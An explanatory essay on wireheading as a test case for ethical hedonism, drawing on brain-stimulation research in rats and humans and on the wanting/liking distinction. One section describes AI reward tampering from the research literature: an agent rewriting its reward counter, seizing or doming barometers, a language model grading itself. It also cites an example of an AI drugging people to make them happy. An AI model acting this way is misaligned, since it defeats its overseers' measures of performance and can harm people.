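# Wireheading and the case for valuing sentience, complexity and truth beyond pleasure

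## What wireheading means and what is in dispute

Wireheading means producing pleasure, or a reward signal, directly, without the events that normally cause it. The usual example is a person with an electrode in the brain who feels intense pleasure at the press of a button and loses interest in food, company and work. AI researchers also use the word for cases where a machine tampers with its own score instead of doing the task the score measures.

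In ethics, wireheading is a test case for hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. If hedonism is true, and a wire gives more pleasure than any ordinary life, then a world full of people on the wire seems to be the best possible world. Many people reject that conclusion and infer that truth, beauty, complexity, or sentient life as such must also be good in itself. Sentience here means the capacity for conscious experience, though some writers use the word only for the capacity for experience that feels good or bad. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay from QRI, a group that studies consciousness, complains that critics use wireheading as a reductio ad absurdum and seldom try to make the strongest case for it.

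### Where the word comes from

The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction, but the idea came from laboratory experiments. In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever for a pulse of current to certain parts of the brain. The American writer Larry Niven used the idea in a detective story, which *Galaxy* magazine printed in January 1969 as "The Organleggers" and which was later reprinted as "Death by Ecstasy". According to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), the story is set in 2123, when the detective Gil Hamilton finds an old friend, Owen Jennison, dead in an armchair with a grin on his face. Jennison has starved over several weeks while a "droud", a device in his skull, fed current to the pleasure centres of his brain. Hamilton doubts that his friend would have chosen to die like this, and it turns out that someone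 wanted Jennison dead.

The 1969 story usually gets credit for the word too, perhaps wrongly. A reader who skimmed it for a forum thread, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, found only "current addiction", and found "wirehead" in "The Defenseless Dead", a Niven story from 1973. That was one person's skim of one copy, so the 1973 date is tentative. Another reader in the thread points to a Cordwainer Smith story from April 1959 as an appearance of the device in fiction before Niven. Writers on AI often trace the term to the rat experiments, as Africa and Ting (2025) do in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, but the experiments are the source of the idea, not the word.

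### Three uses of the word

In its narrow sense, wireheading means stimulating a brain's pleasure centres with electric current. People ordinarily take pleasure in something, such as a meal or a joke, but the pleasure felt by the man in Niven's armchair has no such content.

People also use "wireheading" for a whole life inside a simulation. The best-known example is the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined device that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. These experiences can have plenty of content. A woman in the tank seems to herself to write a great novel and to have friends who admire it, and she is pleased about both. But she has lost contact with reality, since neither the novel nor the friends exist. Objecting to Jennison's last weeks because they were blank gives no reason to object to this woman's life, so the two cases need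 separate arguments.

The wider use of "wireheading" can assume that hedonism is wrong. The Alignment Forum's *Wireheading*, a reference page on a site for AI alignment research, applies the word to any method that produces "counterfeit utility" by maximising a good feeling while failing to realise what we value. A hedonist thinks that the good feeling is the thing to value and that nothing about it is counterfeit. AISafety.info's *What is “wireheading”?*, an introductory article, defines wireheading more neutrally as stimulating an agent's reward mechanism directly, instead of through the achievement of the agent's goals in the world. The article also mentions an AI that wireheads human beings, for instance by pumping them full of heroin because its goal is to make them happy. A footnote concedes that some pure hedonists would see nothing missing.

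An artificial agent wireheads when it takes control of the reward signal that is supposed to measure how well it is doing its task, so that the signal no longer tracks its performance. The reward is a number, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever raised it. The definition applies whether or not the agent feels anything.

Stuart Armstrong, in *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), imagines an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure. It would be wireheading if it rewrote its internal reward counter, seized the world's barometers and set them to high, or built a small dome around each barometer and pumped in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster, but Armstrong hesitates to call it wireheading, because the AI would have changed the atmosphere and not just the instruments. On his definition, an agent wireheads if, instead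 of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow measurement channel, which then stops measuring that goal. "Narrow" is a matter of degree. If the domes grew until they merged into one around the planet, the AI would at some point have gone from tampering with the measurements to achieving the goal.

AI researchers distinguish wireheading from reward hacking, the broader practice of exploiting a badly chosen reward. Africa and Ting use "wireheading" only for cases in which the agent interferes with how the reward is computed or observed, as when a language model's reward is the grade it gives itself. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, makes the distinction in a simple game where an agent has artificial needs and earns reward by relieving them. An agent that keeps dropping a key and picking it up because each pick-up relieves a need is "farming", while one that uses an action that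 resets its needs to zero is wireheading.

Armstrong adds that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder". If the designers care only about a high score in some game, an agent that finds an odd way to raise the score has done its job. Much of the ethical dispute about humans is about a similar question: whether pleasure is a sign that a life is going well or is what a life's going well consists in. A wire in the brain that produces pleasure gives a false sign only on the first view.

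### What hedonists claim

The word "hedonism" covers two claims that are easy to confuse. Psychological hedonists say that only pleasure and pain motivate us. Ethical hedonists say that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of modern utilitarianism, made both claims in the first two sentences of his major work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*.

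Wireheading bears on ethical hedonism, the claim about value, which one can hold while rejecting psychological hedonism, the claim about motives. Parents may want their children to flourish long after the parents are dead and can get no pleasure from it. This counts against psychological hedonism, but an ethical hedonist can accept it and still say that the good in the children's flourishing is the pleasure in it. Even if psychological hedonism were true, ethical hedonism would not follow without the further, controversial premise that all and only the basic objects of our motivation have value.

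Hedonists use "pleasure" broadly, for contentment and the satisfaction of solving a problem as much as for food and sex. Philosophers dispute what all these have in common. On phenomenal accounts, the nature of a pleasure lies in how it feels. On attitudinal accounts it lies in an attitude, such as being pleased that something is so. The choice matters for the wire. Current can plausibly cause a feeling, but it is less obvious what a man with nothing else in his mind would be pleased about. (A defender can answer that he is pleased to be having the sensation.)

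Ethical hedonism is a claim about intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* explains as the value that a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Money has instrumental value because it is good for what it buys. A thing can have both kinds of value, and one can be positive while the other is negative. For example, the pain of a bite is bad in itself but useful if it teaches the victim to avoid whatever bit him.

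Hedonists can accept that knowledge, friendship and art have value. They say this value is instrumental, and that these things are good because they bring pleasure or prevent pain. Wireheading challenges this view because, once a wire supplies the pleasure more easily, hedonists seem to have no reason to keep their friends. Anyone who thinks a reason remains has to base it on something other than pleasure.

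### Good for a person and good for the world

Someone's well-being is what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from other kinds of value with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. If a world that contains one beautiful Vermeer and nobody to look at it is better than an empty world, then something can make a world better without being good for anyone. Welfarists, who hold that well-being is the only value, have to say that the world with the Vermeer is no better.

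The complaint that wireheading leaves something out can therefore mean that the wirehead himself is worse off than he might have been, or that he is as well off as anyone could be but the world is worse for having wireheads in it instead of scientists and painters. A person can consistently believe that pleasure is the only thing that is good for people and that beauty still makes the world better. The conclusion that a world of wireheads is best requires both hedonism about well-being and welfarism, along with the assumption that more well-being makes a better world.

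The philosopher G. E. Moore rejected the distinction in 1903, arguing that "good for me" adds nothing to "good". If I say that pleasure is good for me, he argued, I can mean only that the pleasure I get is good, or that my getting it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Moore assumed his conclusion, that plain "good" is enough for every value judgement we might want to make.

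Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three groups, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to hedonism, a person's well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain in her life. According to desire theories, it is the fulfilment of her desires, which can happen without her knowing it. According to objective list theories, several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

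If a pleasure is just an experience that one wants to continue, hedonism and desire theories are hard to tell apart. Even where they agree on what is good for someone, they may explain it differently. A hedonist says a pleasant experience is good because it is pleasant, while a desire theorist says it is good because the person wants it. Rejecting hedonism is not enough to reject wireheading, because the simplest desire theory counts only the desires a person has now, and by that standard a wirehead who wants only more stimulation is doing very well.

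### Two senses of complexity

Critics of wireheading often appeal to complexity, and they mean two different things by it. *Complexity of value* is the claim that people value many things, which cannot be reduced to one simple principle. For example, the American philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake. The part of his list that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes includes truth, knowledge, beauty, love, friendship, freedom, peace, adventure and good reputation. If no single principle generates the whole list, value is complex in this sense, even though some of the items, such as peace, may be simple.

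*Complexity as a value* is the claim that complex or richly ordered things are good in themselves. Vidal and Delahaye (2019) defend a version of it in *Universal Ethics*. They observe that people want to keep and multiply living beings, books, works of art and scientific theories, and argue that such things have value because of their long computational history. A page of random letters takes more bits to describe than a page of a novel, but on their view it has less value because its computational history is much shorter.

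Either claim can be true without the other. A person who cares about rest, kindness and a clear sky has several values but need not care about complexity. Someone who thinks organised complexity is the only good recognises just one value, as a hedonist does.

### Where the positions part

If most people would refuse the experience machine's more pleasant simulated life because they want real friends and real work, that is some evidence that they value more than pleasure. Hedonists reply that people may distrust the technology or simply cling to the life they already have. People may also have acquired a habit of thought that brings them more pleasure, since someone who cares about books and games for their own sake tends to enjoy them more than someone who is chasing enjoyment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this last kind of reply the hedonist's strongest, and warns against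 dismissing hedonism after a brief look at the thought experiment.

Even if people value truth, beauty and complexity for their own sake, those values may still be arbitrary. Hedonists say that anyone who feels pleasure can tell directly that it is good, whereas a longer list of goods seems to reflect what its compilers happened to like. Their opponents ask why a list of one good should be less arbitrary than a list of six. They also ask whether feeling pleasure shows that it is the only good, or just that it is good.

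Holding these other values may not prevent wireheading. An agent that values knowledge might learn to produce the sense of having understood something without understanding it. One that values complexity might fill the universe with whatever pattern scores highest on its measure of complexity. If every value has a shortcut of this kind, wireheading is a problem for anyone who uses a measure of a goal to pursue it. The hedonist's only special difficulty would be that the shortcut may give her exactly what she values.

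## How valuing only pleasure leads to wireheading

Hedonism leads to wireheading when the claim that only pleasure has value is combined with some claims about brains and costs. The argument has the following steps.

1. Only pleasure has intrinsic value, and only pain has intrinsic disvalue.
2. A world with more pleasure, after subtracting the pain, is better than a world with less.
3. It is possible to produce pleasure directly, as a wire in the brain is supposed to do.
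4. Producing a given amount of pleasure directly takes fewer resources than producing it through ordinary lives.
5. So the best use of resources is to produce pleasure directly.

Steps 1 and 2 are ethical claims that together give the classical utilitarian account of what makes a world good. Steps 3 and 4 are factual claims that could be false even if hedonism is true.

Suppose a planner has 100 units of energy. An ordinary life requires 10 units of energy and contains 8 units of pleasure, net of pain. A minimal mind that only feels stimulated pleasure requires 1 unit of energy and contains 10 units of pleasure. The planner could support ten ordinary lives, with 80 units of pleasure in total, or a hundred minimal minds, with 1,000.

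Most of the gap arises because stimulated minds use less energy, and little of it because they feel more intense pleasure. If each felt only 2 units of pleasure, a quarter of what an ordinary person feels, a hundred of them would still have 200 units in total, compared with 80 for the ten ordinary people the same energy could support. A hedonist may be fond of people and want to keep some, but a mixture produces less pleasure than stimulated minds alone. Each ordinary life the planner keeps uses energy that could have supported ten stimulated minds with 100 units of pleasure in total, so keeping it loses 92 units.

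### Utilitronium

The same argument applies beyond a hundred minds or one planet. Taken to its limit, it favors turning all available matter into utilitronium, also called hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, the philosopher David Pearce thinks that classical utilitarians seem committed to converting all the matter and energy they can reach into utilitronium, including human beings and other animals. They would send out self-replicating probes at close to the speed of light to convert the galaxy and then the surrounding galaxy clusters. If current physics is right, the accelerating expansion of the universe would eventually put the rest out of reach.

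Pearce argues that utilitarians cannot count pleasure for less just because it lies far in the future. So if utilitronium is feasible, they seem to have a duty to work towards it now, even if it is thousands of years away.

Pearce admits that the idea appeals to almost no one, and suggests that one reason is the loss of self. If someone turned my body into uniform bliss, the bliss would not seem to be mine. He points out that people rarely complain of losing their sense of identity during orgasm, and mostly wish it lasted longer. The comparison is not quite fair, because people expect to regain their sense of identity a minute later. Still, a hedonist cannot object to the loss as such, because if pleasure is the only good, it makes no difference in itself whether the pleasure belongs to someone with a past and plans or to a speck of matter with neither.

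### Where the steps could fail

Most critics reject step 1. It is worth seeing first how much a hedonist could gain by questioning the others.

In step 2, "more" pleasure could mean a higher total or a higher average. With the original numbers, the stimulated minds have more either way, with a total of 1,000 against 80 and an average of 10 against 8. If they feel only 2 units each, their total is still higher but their average is lower. A hedonist who cares about the average can therefore refuse to fill the world with huge numbers of faintly pleased minds, but she has no grounds to refuse intensely pleased ones.

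Some philosophers think that we should make people happy but have no reason to create extra happy people. This restriction changes who is wireheaded but doesn't give anyone a reason to avoid it. On this view, the planner should wirehead the ten existing people instead of replacing them with a hundred new minds. If each wireheaded life uses 1 unit of energy and contains 10 units of pleasure, she gets 100 units of pleasure from 10 units of energy, and can use the other 90 units of energy to make the pleasure last longer.

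Step 4 depends on how much mental machinery pleasure requires. In the example, the two options tie if a stimulated mind needs 12.5 units, and ordinary lives are the better option if it needs more. Perhaps nothing can feel pleasure unless it also has memories, desires and a sense of time passing, in which case minds that need as few units as those in the example are impossible. Nobody knows the true requirement, but evolution shaped human lives for survival and reproduction, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were also the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

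Even if pleasure needs a fairly rich mind, it may not need company. Simulating a hundred people who all deal with one another means simulating 4,950 pairs, with each person keeping track of 99 others. A hundred solitary minds would not need this extra computation, so a simulated town full of happy friends is probably an inefficient design for the hedonist's ideal future.

A hedonist might hope that ordinary lives will turn out to produce pleasure with the fewest resources. She would then avoid endorsing a world of wireheads, but only by luck. People who think such a world would be a terrible waste object to it for reasons other than the resources it would use.

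### Choosing for oneself and choosing for a world

The planner's question differs from the one a person faces when somebody offers her a wire. In the planner's world the ten ordinary people never exist, so nobody has to give anything up, but the person who gets the offer has a job, perhaps children, and other people who depend on her.

A person offered a wire that would raise her pleasure from 8 units to 10 should accept if she cares only about her own pleasure. If she is a hedonist who counts everyone's pleasure, she also has to consider how her choice would affect others. Brian Tomasik, on his site Reducing Suffering, uses this concern for others to explain why people would refuse Nozick's experience machine. He imagines a parent who gives a weight of 1 to her own happiness and 0.5 to the happiness of each of her two children. Suppose all three are at 8, which gives a score of 16. If the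 parent takes the wire, she rises to 10, but the neglected children fall to 5 each and the score drops to 15. She should therefore refuse, even though the formula counts only happiness.

If all three take the wire, however, the score is 20. The parent refused because her children needed her, but they would not need her if they were on a working wire too.

Hedonists have a similar practical reply to the idea that everyone should wirehead. Somebody has to build and repair the machines and feed the people attached to them, and as long as others are suffering, there is work that a wirehead cannot do. Pearce argues that self-stimulation is incompatible with intelligence because it is uniformly rewarding, while intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad signals. He says that for the foreseeable future, even strict classical utilitarians must work for lives that can still respond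 to information.

Wireheading still produces more pleasure when the example includes maintenance, although the need for maintenance is a good reason not to start wireheading now. If one ordinary person can look after 90 stimulated minds, the 100 units of energy yield 908 units of pleasure instead of 1,000. If every stimulated mind needs a full-time attendant, each pair uses 11 units of energy and has 18 units of pleasure. The planner then has enough energy for nine pairs, which have 162 units of pleasure in total. That is still about twice the 80 units from ordinary lives alone, provided that the attendants enjoy their lives as much as other ordinary people do.

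A hedonist also has reason to keep the attendants only while they are useful. That reason disappears once a machine can do the repairs for less energy than a person. Helping others likewise stops being a reason once nobody needs help. The practical reply therefore postpones the conclusion until the technology is good enough, and gives no reason to reject it then.

### Rats that stimulate their own brains

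The case for step 3 usually starts with James Olds and Peter Milner, who worked at McGill University in Montreal in the early 1950s. In a 1956 account reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds says they made their discovery by accident, when they aimed an electrode at a midbrain area that controls sleep and missed. They gave the rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and it kept coming back. By rewarding each step in the right direction with a little current, they could steer it almost anywhere in the box. After the rat had gone a day without food, they put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of each arm, and gave it current halfway along the right arm. It stopped there and never reached the food.

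For their 1954 paper, Olds and Milner put rats in a box with a lever that sent current to electrodes in their brains. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever worked for three hours on each day of testing and then did nothing for half an hour. The researchers counted the 30-second intervals in which a rat pressed the lever at least once. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for students, there were 15 rats, with electrodes in various places. Four had them in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain. These four pressed in 75 to 92% of the intervals while the lever worked, and in 6 to 21% when it did not. At some other sites, the current made no difference or discouraged pressing.

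These percentages are a poor measure of speed, since a rat that pressed twice a minute could score as high as one that pressed twice a second. Olds reported in 1956 that the first animal to use the lever pressed about once every five seconds, or some 720 times an hour. The more famous numbers are from *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958). Rats getting no current pressed about 25 times in their first hour and five times or fewer in each hour after that. With current, the rate depended on where the electrode was. It could be as low as 200 an hour towards the front of the forebrain, was often about 5,000 at the back of the hypothalamus, and reached 7,000 in part of the midbrain.

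Olds also measured how much pain the rats would endure for brain stimulation. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks to the feet to reach the stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food endured to reach a meal. Olds concluded that the drive for stimulation could be at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

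In popular accounts the rat presses until it dies. Pearce (2026), in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, complains that this picture, with its 7,000 presses an hour, still dominates public discussion. The animal whose 48-hour record Olds published pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, woke up and went back to pressing. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus never seemed to have had enough, but others did. One with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had an hour a day, and only 1,000 times in total when it had the whole day. (Rats have starved in other experiments, in which food and stimulation were available only during the same short period each day.)

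None of this shows that the rats felt pleasure. In *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, the neuroscientist Norgren (2015) writes that Olds and Milner "brought pleasure into the brain", but the title of their 1954 paper includes only the term "positive reinforcement". A reinforcer is anything that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it just did. Pleasure could explain why the current has that effect, but so could a strong urge with little pleasure.

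The rats' behaviour when the current stopped is hard to fit to either explanation. Olds's first rat at the lever pressed about seven more times and went to sleep, and a single free shock was enough to start it pressing again. That looks like an urge that each dose of current renews. But rats in a maze with current at the end had evidently learned that there was something there worth running for, because their first run of each day got faster, even though they had not yet received any current that day. Their average time for that run fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth.

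### Electrodes in human patients

Human cases ought to settle the matter, because people can say what they feel. The best-known cases come from the psychiatrist Robert Heath, who ran a programme of electrical brain stimulation at Tulane University in New Orleans.

In a 1963 experiment by Heath's group, a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures could press a lever or a button to stimulate one or another of them. The researchers varied which electrode each control activated and how much current it delivered, and recorded what he pressed. In the same year, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* reported on two of Heath's patients and what they said about the stimulation. Heath concluded that patients would stimulate some parts of their brains at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". This casts doubt on using a rat's lever-pressing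 as a measure of its pleasure.

Heath's most notorious patient, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and a history of suicidal depression. He described feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth, and protested when the staff took the device away. Heath used the stimulation to try to change B-19's sexual orientation, and arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute as part of the attempt. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* dates the attempt to 1970, when American psychiatrists still classified homosexuality as a disorder.

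There were other abuses. In *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (2014), Koivuniemi and Otto note that the report on the lever-and-button experiment calls its subject "clearly nonnormal" and never says that he consented or understood the experiment's purpose. They consider the experiment an obvious case of mind control. proto.life's *the shocking thing about the brain* (2018), an article on Lone Frank's book about Heath, says that Heath also tested LSD and another drug on unwitting African-American prisoners at the Louisiana State Penitentiary, allegedly for the CIA. The Mind Hacks blog post *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) found no reliable reference for CIA funding. According to Baumeister's *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (2000), the professional and popular press praised the Tulane research for almost twenty years, and sharp public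 criticism began only in the early 1970s.

The abuses also weaken the evidence, because a psychiatric patient who depends on his doctor and knows what the doctor hopes to hear cannot be relied on to report his own pleasure accurately.

A later case is more useful because the doctors were not trying to produce pleasure. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She soon found that it also produced erotic sensations. She kept the stimulator at three quarters of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength, though these never led to orgasm. At her worst she used it all day. She neglected her family and her hygiene, tampered with the device to get more current, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial.

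She kept doing this even though the current was harming her. While it was on, the left side of her body became weak and partly numb, her verbal abilities declined, and at high settings her heart rhythm was sometimes abnormal. In the last two years the report covers, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety, a sense of unreality and periods of almost complete inactivity. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

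The sensations were certainly pleasant at first, but she does not seem to have had more pleasure in her life than other people have. She pressed far more than her enjoyment would explain, and her pleas for help suggest that she knew it.

In other patients, stimulation seems to have produced something closer to happiness. Koivuniemi and Otto quote a report on a man with epilepsy. The Spanish physiologist José Delgado and two colleagues stimulated his caudate nucleus. He was normally reserved and worried about his illness, but within half a minute he became talkative and friendly, and he went on to joke and sing loudly. The singing lasted about two minutes and the euphoria about ten, and the effect appeared in three separate sessions. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the "morphine like" sensation he got from switching his implant on and off.

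### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues offer an explanation for why the thalamus patient pressed so hard when it did her so little good. They distinguish wanting, the drive to get a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but they depend on partly separate brain processes, and experimenters can change one without the other.

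To show this, the researchers needed a measure of liking that did not depend on how hard an animal works, so they used facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a nasty one, and human infants and other primates react in similar ways. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a 2011 essay that collects these findings, points out that the reactions follow reported pleasure and not just the chemistry of the food. Very strong salt water makes rats gape, and people find it unpleasant. When they are short of salt, rats lick their lips at the same solution and people say they enjoy it.

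Wanting depends heavily on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, while liking seems possible without much of it. Patients with Parkinson's disease have lost many of their dopamine-producing cells, but chocolate milk tastes just as good to them. Drugs that block dopamine reduce people's desire for cocaine and amphetamine without removing the pleasure of taking them. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food and are harder to distract, but show no more sign of enjoying the food. People whose dopamine rises after taking a drug report wanting more of the drug, but do not report liking it more.

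Rats can even want something they have never liked. In one study, rats had only ever tasted salt at a concentration they disliked. When they ran short of salt for the first time, their brains showed signs of wanting it before they could learn that it would now taste good.

Liking depends more on the brain's own opioids, which act on the same receptors as morphine. In 2005 Susana Peciña and Berridge reported injecting an opioid drug into different parts of rats' nucleus accumbens, a small structure in the forebrain. Within one spot of about a cubic millimetre, the drug made the rats lick their lips more at the taste of sugar. In the surrounding tissue, it made them eat more but not lick their lips more. Researchers call such spots hedonic hotspots and have found another in the neighbouring ventral pallidum.

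Newer methods can separate wanting from pleasure more precisely than an electrode, whose current excites every cell around its tip. With optogenetics, researchers make chosen nerve cells sensitive to light and then switch them on or off. Pearce writes in a 2026 essay that switching on dopamine cells in the midbrain reproduces wanting but not necessarily pleasure, while acting on cells with opioid receptors in the ventral pallidum can change pleasure without changing wanting in the same way. He adds that drugs like those now used for diabetes and weight loss seem to reduce craving and leave pleasure largely intact. Pearce campaigns for using technology to abolish suffering and cites no studies for these points, but the first two are what one would expect from Berridge's work.

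Facial reactions are only indirect evidence of what an animal feels, which is what a hedonist cares about. Infants born without most of the upper brain also make faces at sweet and bitter tastes, and they may feel nothing. Lip-licking could therefore indicate a basic reaction that normally leads to pleasure but isn't pleasure itself. Wanting and liking are also not cleanly separated in the brain, since single cells in the ventral pallidum can carry signals for both.

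### If the rat was driven and not blissful

Pearce concludes that Olds's rat was "urgently miserable" rather than blissed out, compelled by a wanting that its liking could not satisfy. His claim that the rat was not in bliss is more secure than his claim that it was miserable. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a 2022 review, describes a rat working for such stimulation as the mirror image of a depressed patient. The rat is energetic, eagerly anticipates the next burst of current and prefers it to food and water. This does not sound like misery, but it does not show that the rat was in bliss either, because eagerness is a form of wanting.

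There is also a clinical reason to doubt that stimulating these circuits must lead to compulsion. Rats in the early mapping studies pressed especially vigorously for current to the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres running through the hypothalamus. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) discusses stimulating the same bundle in people to treat treatment-resistant depression.

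Either way, the rat is a poor example of maximal pleasure. The planner assigned each stimulated mind 10 units of pleasure, but Olds's results don't support assigning a high number to a rat at the lever. If the rat felt more frustration than enjoyment, its number should be negative, and hedonists would have to rank a universe of such rats among the worst possible outcomes. Critics who say a hedonist ought to admire the rat are confusing how hard an animal works with how good it feels.

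The argument does not depend on the rat, though. Step 3 is the claim that pleasure can occur without its normal causes, and the singing epileptic, the morphine-like sensation and morphine itself are better evidence for it. The hotspot experiments support it less than they might seem to, because the drug increased the rats' liking for sugar already in their mouths rather than creating pleasure by itself. Nobody yet knows whether intense liking could be produced with no taste, joke or good news to attach it to, and sustained for years. But no law of nature seems to forbid it, and steps 4 and 5 concern what would be best if it were possible.

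A reader who commented on *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* suggested that a proper machine would stimulate wanting as well as liking, so that its user wanted exactly what she was getting. A designer could instead stimulate only liking. The wirehead would then lie still and enjoy herself, with no urge to press anything, no ulcerated finger, and no wish for someone to take the device away. She would be neither driven nor secretly miserable, so a critic would have to explain what is wrong with her life even though the pleasure is real.

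## Hedonists who accept the result

A hedonist can answer that nothing is wrong with her life, and that a world full of people like her would be the best possible world. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble, 2016) describes a similar answer as the standard hedonist response to the experience machine. Hedonists usually accept that a life in the machine would be best for a person, and try to explain why some people feel otherwise.

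Hedonist philosophers mostly defend hedonism in general rather than wireheading in particular. But anyone they convince that only pleasure is good has accepted the most disputed step in the argument for wireheading.

### What people picture

Hedonists often say that people recoil from a life of pure pleasure because they picture it wrongly. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought the word "pleasure" was partly to blame, because it makes people think of coarser pleasures and ones that lead to greater pain later. He used it to mean any feeling that is desirable as a feeling.

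Some of what people picture, such as boredom and dependence, would make the life less pleasant. Boredom is unpleasant, so a bored wirehead isn't getting the pleasure the wire is supposed to provide. Hedonists can count dependence as bad if the supply might fail or if craving replaces enjoyment, as it seems to have done for the woman with the thalamic electrode. They can also stipulate that the life has neither problem. The philosopher Fred Feldman did so with Porky, an imaginary man who spends many years happily having sex with pigs. Porky has no human friends and no interesting knowledge, but he never catches a disease and never feels lonely or bored. Bramble writes that another philosopher, Chris Heathwood, thinks we rate Porky's well-being too low because we confuse his life's lack of things like dignity and achievement with his being badly off.

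Loss of self is harder to rule out by assumption. A wireheaded person might keep her memories and character, but people turned into utilitronium would not, and a hedonist has to accept that loss.

In *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), Joe Carlsmith rejects hedonism but agrees that people are too quick to sneer at optimal pleasure. He writes that anyone who could experience it would see it "not as a twitching lab rat on a heroin drip" but as something sublime and full of life and love.

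A better picture may not remove the objection, though. Bramble thinks that many people can keep the stipulations in mind, set aside their fears and biases, and still judge that the experience machine would not be best for a person. And even if hedonists can explain away an objection, that doesn't give us a reason to believe hedonism.

### Knowing pleasure by having it

In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Neil Sinhababu (2024) argues that we should give up all our moral beliefs except the belief that pleasure is good and whatever follows from it. He starts with an argument for giving up all of them, which runs roughly as follows.

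1. When people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them is mistaken.
2. People disagree widely about basic moral questions.
3. So people make a great many moral mistakes.
4. When mistakes about a subject are this common, we should keep only the beliefs about it that we formed in a reliable way.
5. If moral mistakes are this common, there is no reliable way of forming moral beliefs.
6. So we should give up all our moral beliefs.

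Step 1 assumes that moral questions have objective answers, which some philosophers deny. In support of step 2, Sinhababu recalls the end of the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus's son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with their mistress's suitors. The poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu thinks that moral beliefs often shape factual ones, so that people who already believe men should rule women easily come to believe that women are less rational. This answers the objection that people in different cultures share basic values and disagree only about the facts. Even universal agreement may have causes unrelated to truth. For example, if all cultures think that people should provide for their elderly parents, the reason may be that parents are in charge of their children's moral education.

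Sinhababu then rejects step 5, because he thinks there is one reliable way of forming moral beliefs: phenomenal introspection, or attending to an experience to find out what it is like. Someone looking at a lemon can tell that her experience of yellow is bright, and someone enjoying herself can tell that her experience is good. When Sinhababu occasionally doubts that pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something tasty and is convinced again. He can introspect only his own pleasures, but if another person had exactly the same experience, it would be just as bright or just as good. He therefore thinks that everyone's pleasure is good.

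A shorter version of the argument appears in Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023), which measures the reliability of a process by the proportion of true beliefs it produces. If 954 out of 1,000 are true, another belief from that process has a 95.4% chance of being true, provided we know nothing else about the belief. Introspection is reliable on non-moral questions, such as whether an experience of sound has volume, so Sinhababu trusts it about pleasure too. He compares this to Galileo trusting his telescope about the moons of Jupiter because it was reliable about distant things on earth. Sinhababu also thinks that introspection evolved to be accurate, while our other ways of forming moral beliefs did not. He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

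If Sinhababu is right, pleasure from a wire is as good as any other pleasure that feels the same. We can learn what a pleasure is like by introspection, but not what caused it. People who object that the wirehead has no friends and understands nothing are relying on moral beliefs that he thinks they should give up.

Carlsmith replies that Sinhababu's kind of argument confuses feeling good with being good. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, can agree that pleasure feels good and that nobody is mistaken about how it feels, but deny that this gives anyone a reason to promote it. Introspection can detect brightness in an experience of yellow because brightness is part of what the experience is like, but it is much less clear that "people ought to bring this about" is part of what a hot bath is like.

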